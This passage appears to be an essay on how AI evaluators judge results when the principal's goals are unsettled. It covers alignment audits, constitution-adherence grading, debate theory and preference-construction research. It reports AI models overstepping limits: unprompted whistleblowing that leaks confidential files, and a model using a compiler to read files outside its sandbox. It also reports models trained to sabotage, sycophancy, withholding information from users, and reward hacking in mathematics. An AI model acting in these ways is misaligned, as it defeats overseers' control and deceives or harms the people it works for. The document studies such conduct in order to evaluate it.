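Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know the model has it, but that doesn't settle whether the behaviour is a fault. Overt sabotage is easy to classify as a fault, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 study in which auditing caught models trained to sabotage the company. But one of AuditBench's models flatters users in a "sensible and appropriate way", and another cares so much about animals that it withholds information from users who might harm them, which an animal charity might ask for. The list of planted behaviours also leaves out Llama's own quirks, which the researchers did not remove,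 so an investigator could report a real problem and still fail.

### When the behaviour is clear but the fault is disputed

An audit can show whether a model will blow the whistle without settling whether it should. In Petri's first trials, Anthropic saw models disclose apparent wrongdoing by the organisations they worked for, without being asked. To study this, researchers placed models in fictional companies, gave them routine tasks such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. They then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models tried to report the wrongdoing much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, and less often when the company's leaders were not involved in it.

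Some models reported companies for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. These models misunderstood the facts, and almost any principal would call that a fault. Cases of real fraud are harder to judge. Suppose the bus contractor did bill for trips that never ran, and the model emails the records to the state auditor. A taxpayer may be delighted, while the council's lawyer may object that software leaked confidential files based on a few invoices. If some council members took a share of the money, it is also unclear whose wishes the model should have followed. More transcripts would show how often the model sends the email and which instructions stop it, but they would not settle whether it should send it.

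Anthropic accepts that whistleblowing by AI could in principle prevent some large-scale harms, but considers it generally inappropriate for current systems, which often have incomplete information and misinterpret what they have. Accidental leaks could also seriously violate people's privacy. These reasons might not hold for a better-informed model, even if it behaved in exactly the same way. For now, Anthropic has decided that less whistleblowing is better, and the judge model in its audit measures how much occurs.

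Unprompted initiative raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's GPT models had the lowest rates of it in the January 2026 audit. A company that wants an assistant to do only what it is told would welcome this, but a customer might not if their assistant noticed a payment going to a scammer and let it through.

Even when people agree on every detail of an incident, they still have to decide how bad it was. An outside partner testing Fable 5.1 found that, in one of thousands of trials, the model had used a compiler to read files outside its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. The partner called this a borderline case. Anthropic concluded that models without clear instructions about a task's boundaries will use every tool they have. It rated the incident low severity, partly because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test, but a stricter reader could accept all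 of these facts and rate it higher.

### Grading a model against its developer's constitution

A developer can reduce such disputes by writing down what it wants. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models, and describes itself as the "final authority" on them. Anthropic uses the document in training and promises to report how its models depart from it, including in its system cards.

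In 2026 those system cards began to include AI-graded results. Anthropic gave adherence to the constitution its own section in the April card for Claude Mythos Preview. The online summary *Constitutional Adherence* describes the method. An investigator model is briefed on 40 areas where the constitution is specific enough that following it differs from what any well-behaved model would do by default. It builds scenarios that force the tested model to choose between the two, and each transcript gets a score from −3, for a clear violation, to +3. The evaluation covers 15 dimensions. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence. The September audit also scored actions that clearly violate the constitution's "letter or spirit".

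This method works best on questions the developer has already settled. When the constitution leaves a question to judgement, the grader has to supply part of the standard, and two models can interpret the same passage differently.

Anthropic describes several checks on the September assessment. Experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand. Researchers also tested whether models judge work more leniently when they believe Claude wrote it. Mythos 5.1 does so slightly, though the audit's judge was Mythos 5. The researchers also gave Mythos 5 access to internal discussions and asked it whether a draft of the alignment section was fair. It judged the draft accurate and unusually candid. None of these checks measures how often the AI judge and a careful human reader agree on what the constitution requires. That figure would matter most here because the judge is a Claude model trained to follow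 the constitution it applies.

Some outside evidence agrees with Anthropic's results. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) found that the violation rate against Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6. The rate against OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, fell from 11.7 percent for GPT-4o to 3.6 percent for GPT-5.2. The study could not separate the effect of training on these documents from the effects of general improvement or of the models recognizing that they were being tested.

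Even a violation rate of zero would mean only that the model behaves as its developer wants. If the constitution discourages leaking but the council wants the model to report fraud to the state, the model can pass the audit and still not report fraud.

### Finding behaviour that nobody had ruled on

An audit can still help an undecided principal by showing it behaviour it had not considered. Some scenarios in Anthropic's September audit are meant to bring out surprising behaviour, whether or not it is harmful. Anthropic also considers individual findings informative regardless of the average scores, and gets the most from Petri when people read the transcripts closely.

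The council has probably never debated whether its planning software may write to the state auditor. If an audit found that the model did so in 30 of 100 staged conversations, the council could discuss the question and decide for itself before the software handled real invoices. It could read what the model wrote, consult its lawyer and perhaps decide that the model should report suspected fraud only to the city's own inspector. It could then add that rule to the next audit as a separate dimension.

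But audits are poor at finding behaviours that nobody has thought to look for. Anthropic lists several blind spots in its September audit, including very long tasks, groups of AI agents working together and conversations in languages other than English. Mythos 5 reviewed the draft and wrote that the list should also have included thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of sessions. The judge's list of dimensions narrows the search further, since a transcript that fits none of them may never reach a human reader.

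AuditBench provides some evidence that an audit can also narrow what its readers look for. Petri's default seeds at the time mostly staged high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those who had only chat. They were better at spotting models that defer to users who are wrong, finding them in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But they found the models with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for investigators without the summaries. In half the runs with summaries, the investigator used its questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries almost never raised.

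## Must an AI evaluator already contain the goal it judges by?

An audit can measure how often a model leaks documents, but someone has to decide whether leaking is a fault. The same problem arises whenever an evaluator ranks one result above another for a principal that has not settled what it values. As a numbered argument, the objection runs:

1. A verdict that one result is better than another depends on a standard.
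2. If the principal has not fixed that standard, it comes from somewhere else: the person who wrote the rubric, the evaluator's training, or chance.
3. So the verdict does not report what the principal wants.

The first step is hard to deny. Even plan C, which loses to plans A and B on both trips and coverage, is worse only if trips and coverage are what matter. Factual checks need a standard too. An evaluator that flags double-counted passengers assumes that forecasts should be accurate. The council would agree to that without a vote, so the objection applies only to the part of the goal that is still open. Much of evaluating a bus plan, such as checking its costs, forecasts and timetables, doesn't depend on that part.

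The third step allows for luck. An evaluator that picks plan B may pick what the council would have chosen, but a coin toss could do the same, and it wouldn't show what the council wants. The council could also tell the evaluator to choose whichever plan it likes. That would make the choice legitimate, but the council still wouldn't have learned anything about its own priorities.

The second step is where most of the disagreement lies.

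### What picking a winner commits an evaluator to

Suppose an evaluator gives ridership a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and coverage the rest:

score = *w* × (daily trips ÷ 100,000) + (1 − *w*) × (share of residents near a stop)

Plan A scores *w* + 0.70(1 − *w*), and plan B scores 0.80*w* + 0.95(1 − *w*). Plan A is ahead by 0.20*w* on ridership and behind by 0.25(1 − *w*) on coverage, so it wins only when *w* exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56.

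| Weight on ridership (*w*) | Plan A | Plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.850 | 0.875 | B |
| 5/9 | 0.867 | 0.867 | Tie |
| 0.60 | 0.880 | 0.860 | A |

A weight of 5/9 corresponds to the break-even rate of 800 daily trips for a point of coverage. An evaluator that scores plans this way picks A if *w* is above 5/9 and B if it is below. A judge model that writes three paragraphs on the merits of busy streets and then recommends plan A has also judged the extra trips to be worth the lost coverage, even if it never states a weight.

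The evaluator could instead use a cutoff, such as rejecting any plan that leaves more than a quarter of residents without a nearby stop. It would then choose B, but someone still had to set the cutoff at a quarter.

Equal weights favour plan B when trips are measured against 100,000. But if the current network carries 60,000 trips a day, the evaluator could just as reasonably measure each plan against that figure. Plan A would then score 1.67 on ridership and plan B 1.33, and equal weights would favour A by 1.18 to 1.14. Neither unit is wrong, so even equal weights can't settle the choice until someone picks the units.

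The evaluator can still reject plan C, which loses at every value of *w*.

### Rubric writers, training and chance

When the standard comes from a rubric, small choices of wording can decide the verdict. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had AI judges check 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of OpenAI's rules requires the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. In one example, the judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, even though those answers might have saved a life. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the rule's narrow language instead of its spirit.

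Better drafting would fix that rule, but no list of principles covers every case. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much such lists leave open. They borrowed the legal idea of *discretion*, the room a judge has when the law does not dictate the outcome. They used two public datasets of paired AI responses in which human annotators had marked the one they preferred. For each pair, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o assess which response better satisfied each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty.

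The 21 principles agreed on some pairs of responses, meaning that at least one favoured a response and none favoured the other. They conflicted on 15 to 20 percent of pairs, and on others none favoured either response. In the last two cases, the annotator has to choose on some other basis. Adding principles may not help much, because a new principle that decides a pair the others left open is also likely to conflict with an old one on another pair.

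Even when the principles agreed on which response was better, human annotators chose the other one in 28.9 percent of cases in one collection and 14.4 percent in the second. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, which may be too harsh, because the annotators were not working from these 21 principles and may have cared about something the list left out. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some of the principles.

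AI judges used their discretion differently from people. In the first collection, the human annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly put support for democracy, human rights and non-Western views at the top. Buyl and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings as the percentage of pairs of principles that appeared in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 0 percent and reversed ones 100 percent. The distance from the human ranking was 35 percent for GPT-4o, 37 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3. A developer who replaced the human annotators with one of these models would therefore have changed the priorities even if the written principles stayed the same.

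### One specification, three judges

AI judges can also disagree with one another about the same text. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's full Model Spec to Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge labelled 5,000 responses from OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Claude labelled 48.1 percent of the responses non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5 percent for o3 and 36.5 percent for Gemini.

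Two judges can flag the same number of responses without flagging the same ones, so Zhang and colleagues also compared verdicts response by response. Claude and o3 agreed 67.5 percent of the time, Claude and Gemini 72.4 percent, and o3 and Gemini 76.8 percent. The average is about 72 percent, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two judges that each flagged 40 percent of responses at random, roughly the average rate here, would both flag 16 percent of responses and both pass 36 percent, so they would agree on 52 percent.

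*Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With these figures, κ = (0.7225 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42, which matches the value Zhang and colleagues report. A kappa of 1 means the judges always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance. These three judges achieved 42 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance, a level researchers usually call moderate.

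Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the specification, not from oversights. One user asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college, and the model supplied one. The o3 judge passed the response because it contained no false statements, while Claude flagged it because omitting well-established theories made it less accurate. Another user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini accepted this as a polite refusal in the user's own interest, but Claude objected that the story belonged to the user's family, who were entitled to have it rewritten.

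The specification was the same each time, so the differences came from the judges. Because no judge was always the strictest, a developer couldn't remove the disagreement by adjusting one judge's threshold.

These figures probably overstate how often judges disagree about everyday requests, because Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to force a choice between two good values. Newer models may also agree more. But agreement alone would not answer the objection. If all three judges had learned to favour busy bus routes, they would agree on plan A regardless of the council's priorities.

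Sometimes the specification gives no reason to prefer one response to another. When a user in danger asked how to make weapons for self-defence, OpenAI's models all refused to explain how to build a firearm, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every response. Most people would probably prefer the responses with suggestions, but a judge asked to pick the best one would have needed to have that preference already.

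An AI judge may have no preference between two options, and a forced choice can hide this. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 language models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", each did so in between 48 and 100 percent of comparisons. Most earlier tests had required models to choose one of the two values. AI judges are known to favour answers based on their position, so a judge forced to choose between plans A and B might pick the one listed first, and its verdict would look the same as a considered one.

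Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a principle does not determine how it should be applied. When principles conflict or don't settle a case, someone has to make a further judgement, perhaps in the annotators' instructions, in a rule for breaking ties or in the method for combining votes. The final label, "better" or "worse", doesn't record that judgement. Razeghi compares the problem to law, where courts accept a judge's discretion as long as the judge gives reasons that others can review. An evaluator could likewise report that it chose plan B because it valued a point of coverage at 1,000 trips. The evaluator would still have chosen that number, but the council could see it and reject it.

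### Where debate theory puts the target

The mathematical theory of debate assumes a target from the start, even though neither debater has to be trusted and a person can give the verdict.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) describe this assumption openly in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They write that research on scalable oversight represents people's true preferences as a function that is "hard for us to compute, but easy for an AI". The function takes a situation and returns the desired action. For the council, the situation would be the bus plans with all their consequences, and the function would return the plan to adopt. An answer would then exist, but the council couldn't work it out.

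Lechner and colleagues ask how two debaters could learn this function if nobody tells them the right answers. In each round, the debaters receive a new question, propose an answer, argue about it and see the human judge's verdict. The theory represents the judge as a *verifier*, a rule that turns a question and a debate into a verdict. The debaters don't know which verifier they face, only the set of candidates it belongs to. By definition, for each question, every verifier has exactly one answer that a debater can successfully defend against any reply, so each verifier fixes exactly one target.

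With such a verifier, verdicts can be enough to find the target. For each set of candidates, Lechner and colleagues define the *debate learning dimension* as the smallest limit on total mistakes that debaters can guarantee if they cooperate and do not choose at random. If this number is finite, they can learn the target. In one example, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opposing debaters who each pursue a sensible strategy can be wrong in half of all rounds.

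When the learning dimension is large, a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many mistakes in debate. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some sets of verifiers, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of wrong verdicts multiplied by the learning dimension. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, a few false answers cause only about that many extra mistakes in the long run.

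In this theory, a verdict is "wrong" if it differs from the true verifier's. The theory can therefore describe a council that knows its priorities and sometimes misjudges a case, but not one whose priorities are unsettled. If the council favours ridership in March and coverage in June, at least one of the two verdicts must be an error under the theory, even if nothing about the council determines which.

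*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* takes its standard of correctness from people's answers to particular questions. Its motivating example is an AI that drafts a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and "correctness is defined by human judgement". The debaters narrow their dispute to a few passages for a person to rule on. The theory models this person as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question.

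The oracle's answers can vary. Suppose a researcher asks an AI to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. One debater drops a study and must state the probability that a person would call it flawed, say three in four. If the other debater objects, a group of people examine the study, and the first debater wins if about three quarters of them call it flawed.

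This allows for limited disagreement among councillors. The theory counts an answer as correct when the full procedure, including human judgements, would return it more than two thirds of the time. If the council is evenly split between plans A and B, neither plan passes that threshold, and the theorems don't apply. The paper also leaves open what happens when the oracle answers some questions wrongly, which again assumes that those questions have right answers.

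Assuming a target is reasonable for a theory about the knowledge gap, but the council has a target gap.

### Exact checking and a disputed aim

Mathematics has the most reliable evaluators of any field. A proof-checking program such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof, and its verdict doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Yet in the autumn of 2026, many mathematicians disagreed with OpenAI about what AI proofs were for.

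On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The medallists accepted that AI could now solve important open problems. They objected that AI companies treat solved problems as a benchmark, according to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026), a Chinese news article. For mathematicians, solving a problem is only a means to understanding and a proxy for it. Solving a famous problem usually takes a new idea, which other mathematicians then discuss, simplify and eventually teach to students. The medallists warned that mass-producing true-or-false results could destroy the conditions in which such ideas develop.

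Peter Scholze, one of the medallists who signed, had already called human understanding the goal of mathematical research in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, where he welcomed an earlier declaration. If that is the goal, an AI can reward hack by raising the number of solved problems without advancing mathematics much. A proof checker can't prevent this, because the proofs may all be valid.

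In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published ten days after the declaration, OpenAI emphasised a different benefit, arguing that mathematical discoveries may lead to a wide range of applications. The company announced that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It was working with an independent group of advisers on how to review and communicate the results.

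On 6 October OpenAI released more than 350 AI-generated findings, some of which were later corrected or withdrawn, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics responded in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". It added that OpenAI had ignored its own advisers, who began their first statement by saying that AI companies should not test advanced problems on internal models.

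The dispute over aims would have continued even if all 350 findings had been correct. It is partly a conflict between groups that each know what they want, which is a different problem from a single principal having an unsettled goal. But "understanding" is also an unsettled standard. In a response published by Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians have moved from geometric constructions to computer-assisted proofs, and to arguments thousands of pages long that no one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects AI to continue this history, even if it takes many mathematicians to interpret one result.

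An evaluator that scored proofs for the understanding they provide would have to decide whether to give a high mark to a proof that takes a whole community to interpret. Scholze and Nguyen might give the evaluator different instructions on this, and Lean could certify the proof in either case.

### Inferring the target from past choices

A principal that has never stated its standard may still have left evidence of one. Suppose the council voted last year to keep a suburban bus route. Cancelling it would have gained 900 daily trips elsewhere but lost one percentage point of coverage, so the vote suggests that the council values a point at no less than 900 trips. Suppose it also refused to extend another route because gaining one more point of coverage would have meant losing 1,200 trips. An evaluator could infer that a point is worth between 900 and 1,200 trips, which puts *w* between about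 0.45 and 0.53. Plan B wins anywhere in that range. The standard would then come from the principal, and the second step of the objection would fail.

Buyl and colleagues found some evidence that AI can learn priorities this way. They examined *reward models*, which developers train on people's choices to predict which response people will prefer. Two reward models trained on the first collection were 14 and 21 percent away from the human ranking of principles, while the general-purpose models were 35 to 53 percent away. The advantage was smaller on the second collection, where both reward models were about 16 percent away and the general-purpose models were 16 to 25 percent away.

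The reward models also learned behavior that a principal might not want to keep. On the first collection, they went against agreed principles in 22 to 23 percent of cases, nearly as often as the human annotators. The priorities also didn't carry over to two language models trained with the reward models, which ended up 71 and 44 percent away from the human ranking.

Past choices are a good guide when the principal had a stable standard, applied it knowingly and still holds it. The council may have kept the suburban route because a state grant required it, or because nobody had told the councillors about the 900 trips, but the records would show the same vote whatever the reason. An election may since have replaced half the members. The old choices also need to resemble the new one. Someone who would give up 900 trips to save one point of coverage might not give up 20,000 to save 25 points,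 and ten years of votes on fares would be little help in predicting either choice.

An evaluator could instead ask the council to compare new pairs of imaginary plans, with each pair chosen to halve the possible range of *w*. If the council has a fixed weight and answers perfectly, ten answers narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. But if the true weight is 0.6 and the council's first answer mistakenly indicates that it is below 0.5, every later answer will push the estimate up towards 0.5, and it will never reach 0.6. A more careful method would repeat some questions to catch such mistakes. Lechner and colleagues' result on wrong verdicts is a reason to do this.

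An evaluator that has found the standard must also apply it. If the standard is a single number like *w*, a few lines of ordinary code can do the weighing, but values described in words are harder to apply. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its instructions, then gave it dilemmas where those values conflicted. A few models' choices moved closer to their rankings, but many models' choices moved further away, including those of the Claude models.

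Inference is riskiest when the principal has no fixed standard, because the method can still produce one. Suppose the council gave up 900 trips to keep a route that added one point of coverage, then cancelled a similar route to gain only 600 trips. The first vote implies that a point is worth at least 900 trips, and the second implies that it is worth at most 600. An evaluator that treats the difference as noise might average the two figures to 750 trips per point and recommend plan A. It would present this as the council's own preference, although 750 fits neither vote and the council may have had no exchange rate in mind before it saw the plans.

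## Do people's criteria exist before they see the results?

An evaluator that averages the council's two votes to 750 trips per point assumes that the council had a number in mind. Psychologists have long doubted that people have such numbers before they are asked. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) opens with a joke, taken from Tversky and Thaler, about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." If preferences are like the third umpire's pitches, people form them when asked to state them.

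People might already have values that they read with some error, or they might know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Or they might build their values while answering the question. Slovic thought the evidence favoured the last view, at least for decisions that are important, complex and unfamiliar.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In an experiment published in 1973, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets like this one:

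| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 1 in 12 | 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 10 in 12 | 5 chips |

Each chip was worth 25 cents, and both bets were worth 9 chips on average. Each person first chose one of the bets, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The two answers ought to agree, since someone who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it than for the other.

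People chose the two bets about equally often but priced the long shot higher about 88 percent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87 percent priced the long shot higher. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*.

This inconsistency can cost people money. Someone might prefer the safe bet but value it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for 12 chips, let them swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for 8. They have then lost 4 chips and hold neither bet, so the cycle can repeat. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people persisted in this pattern, losing money without ever playing a bet.

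The form of the question seems to cause the reversal. When people name a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, often not far enough, so the 79 chips raise the price. When they choose, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. In a later study, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent when the prizes were things such as a dinner or a cinema pass, which have no dollar amount to start from.

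Another experiment is closer to the council's problem. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. Sixty-seven percent picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 percent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

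The council might likewise choose plan B because it seems wrong to leave people without a bus. But if asked how many daily trips a point of coverage is worth, the same members might say 500, which favours plan A. An evaluator inferring the council's priorities could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which question it asked.

The economists Grether and Plott designed a 1979 study to discredit psychologists' work on preference reversals. They used stronger incentives and had economists run the sessions, but still found reversals. Later experiments did eliminate them, in markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. These experiments don't show whether practice uncovered preferences people already had or the penalties taught them to build consistent ones. A council that rarely redesigns its bus network gets little such practice.

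### Criteria that change during grading

People who give work to an AI can look at the results before settling on a standard. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that grading actual outputs changes a person's grading criteria, an effect they named *criteria drift*.

They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build evaluators for the output of a language model. It works in four steps:

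1. A language model reads the developer's instructions for the task and suggests pass-or-fail criteria. The developer can edit these, delete them or add others.
2. A language model writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as computer code or as instructions for an AI judge.
3. While this is going on, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen picks the check that agrees best with the developer's marks, and reports how well they agree.

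Nine people who built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The sample task was to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags.

Five of the nine people wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided to pass outputs if most of the items were proper nouns.

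The rule about hashtags seemed clear until participants saw that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike". One participant wanted the name left out entirely, while another only wanted the symbol removed. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol, so it worked only for the second. A third participant, who was also rethinking the rule, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

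In a longer version of the paper, Shankar and colleagues report that several participants went back and changed their earlier grades. One participant instead twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. An evaluator fitted to those marks would have learned a standard that the participant no longer held. Grading before writing any criteria helped, and one of the two people who did so discovered rules missing from the instructions. But people still kept refining their criteria as they graded more.

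Some of these criteria depended on the particular outputs. Nobody needs to decide how many proper nouns are enough until a model returns a mixed list, and with a different model the question might never have come up. Shankar and colleagues therefore doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time. They compare the situation to a court of law, where new cases keep the criteria from ever being fully settled.

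Nine volunteers working on one small task can't show how common criteria drift is. Participants who accepted "most" instead of "all" may have lowered their expectations of the model rather than changed their idea of a good output.

### Is it drift, overfitting or noise?

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria people wrote before and after seeing AI answers. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's services. Everyone first wrote criteria based only on the request to the AI, such as a question about losing weight. They then read three answers and revised their criteria. Five language models did the same.

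The criteria drifted again. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand until they had read some answers, and then wrote an average of 4.2 each. One dietitian banned the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them, but the answer probably only reminded the dietitian of a disapproval held for years.

Other criteria seem to have come from the answers themselves. After one answer began by telling the user that a product was a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to do this right away. The experts, the ordinary users and the language models all wrote more criteria about features the answers already had after reading them. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is real drift or *overfitting*, which in machine learning means fitting a set of examples so closely that what is learned doesn't carry over to new ones. Everyone in the study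 saw the answers, so some of the new criteria may also have come from having a second try.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output, but a participant in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted a rule that everyone must look at 20 examples first. Both could be good advice, because a dietitian has professional standards that a persuasive answer might weaken, while someone building a new kind of software may have no standards yet.

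Some apparent drift may be noise. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers did not know an idea would be repeated. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings were much less stable, so one person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person's view had changed.

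But the importance that the researchers placed on qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed about the same. That fits the idea of a body temperature read with a bad thermometer better than it fits a standard invented on the spot. The instability still matters for AI evaluators. Zhang, Wang and Chen tuned one to the first set of ratings and used it to select new ideas. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared after a correction for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. (That change was itself within the range of chance, so the correction is uncertain too.)

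Criteria can also change for the worse. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated AI answers over three rounds. They reduced a long list of criteria to a few overall impressions, and treated the number of references as a sign of quality even when the references weren't credible or relevant. Similarly, a council that came to prefer the bus plan with the longest appendix would have changed its criteria without getting closer to knowing what it wanted.

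### Revealing, refining and constituting a target

These studies lump together several kinds of change. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, offer a theory that separates them. They use the term *target emergence* for the process by which a target becomes determinate as people engage with candidate results. In the usual picture, a person starts with a target and the AI's work gets closer to it. Fourati and colleagues let the target change as well:

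Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ)

Here G is the target, t counts the rounds of interaction, and H is the history so far, including everything the person has seen, said and judged. Φ is whatever process turns that history into the next target. The equation fits almost any behaviour, even a target that never changes, so the theory's substance lies in the three kinds of change it distinguishes.

A person *reveals* a target when they already had it but hadn't managed to express it. In Fourati and colleagues' example, a researcher knows what a paper contributes but finds the right words only after comparing several drafts. A councillor may always have wanted people to reach the hospital without changing buses, but only realise that nobody wrote this down when plan A requires passengers to change.

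A person *refines* a target when they make a broad aim more specific without changing its direction. The council may always have intended to judge plans on coverage. After looking at plan B, it might decide that a stop counts only if a bus comes at least every half hour.

A person *constitutes* a target when the standard of success itself changes. Fourati and colleagues describe a designer who at first wants a minimalist look but, after exploring alternatives, judges designs by how accessible they are. The council might notice that plan B would let night-shift workers get to work, and begin to judge networks by how many jobs people can reach instead of by ridership or coverage.

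The dietitian's ban on the paleo diet was probably a revealed target, and the looser rule about proper nouns looks like a refined one. None of the studies of AI outputs clearly shows a constituted target. Slovic's reversals come closer, because many people seem to have had no ranking of the bets before someone asked for one. But those reversals concern quick choices rather than lasting goals.

Better inference can uncover a revealed target. The councillor's wish about the hospital already exists, so an evaluator could discover it from old speeches or by asking a good question. With a refined target, inference can identify only part of what the council will want. The evaluator could work out that the council cares about how often buses come, but a limit of 20 or 40 minutes might fit the records just as well as 30.

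When people form their criteria in response to the results, better inference about their past can make the evaluator more confident of the wrong answer. If the council has never considered access to jobs, an evaluator that reads ten years of minutes perfectly will conclude that the council doesn't use this criterion. That would be true today, but it would no longer be true if the council later judged its new network by access to jobs.

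### The case for a hidden preference

Someone who believes in stable preferences can reply that the council's standard only seemed to change. Suppose the council has always cared most about residents who have no other way to travel, and it learned from plan B that many night-shift workers don't own cars. Then its beliefs about the town changed while its basic value stayed the same. An evaluator given both the value and the fact could have suggested the new criterion before the council thought of it. Many apparent changes of goal may be like this.

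Fourati and colleagues accept that hidden preferences explain some revealed targets. They argue that this explanation is weaker for refined targets, which began only as a broad direction, and for constituted targets, where the standard itself changed. But their conclusion follows partly from how they define these categories. Someone who favors the hidden-preference explanation can accept the definition of a constituted target and still deny that any real case meets it.

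The road safety experiment is harder for the defender to explain. The people who chose a programme and the people who filled in a missing figure had nearly the same facts, so different beliefs can't explain the gap between 67 and 4 percent. The defender could say that one of the two questions distorts people's true preferences, but would then need a reason to trust the other. A basic value can also be too vague to decide between options. Even if "serve residents better" is a stable value, it doesn't rank plan A against plan B.

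Fourati and colleagues suggest a better test. Researchers would show people with similar starting goals different but equally reasonable series of proposals. If participants are uncovering preferences they already had, they should end up with similar standards whichever series they saw. If their final standards differ systematically, the proposals probably helped to form them. This would not be conclusive, because ordinary learning and changes of mind can produce similar results. The paper is theoretical and reports no such experiment.

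### Predicting what people would want after reflection

Another reply is that although the council has no standard today, the right target is the standard it would reach after thinking carefully, and a good enough evaluator could predict that standard.

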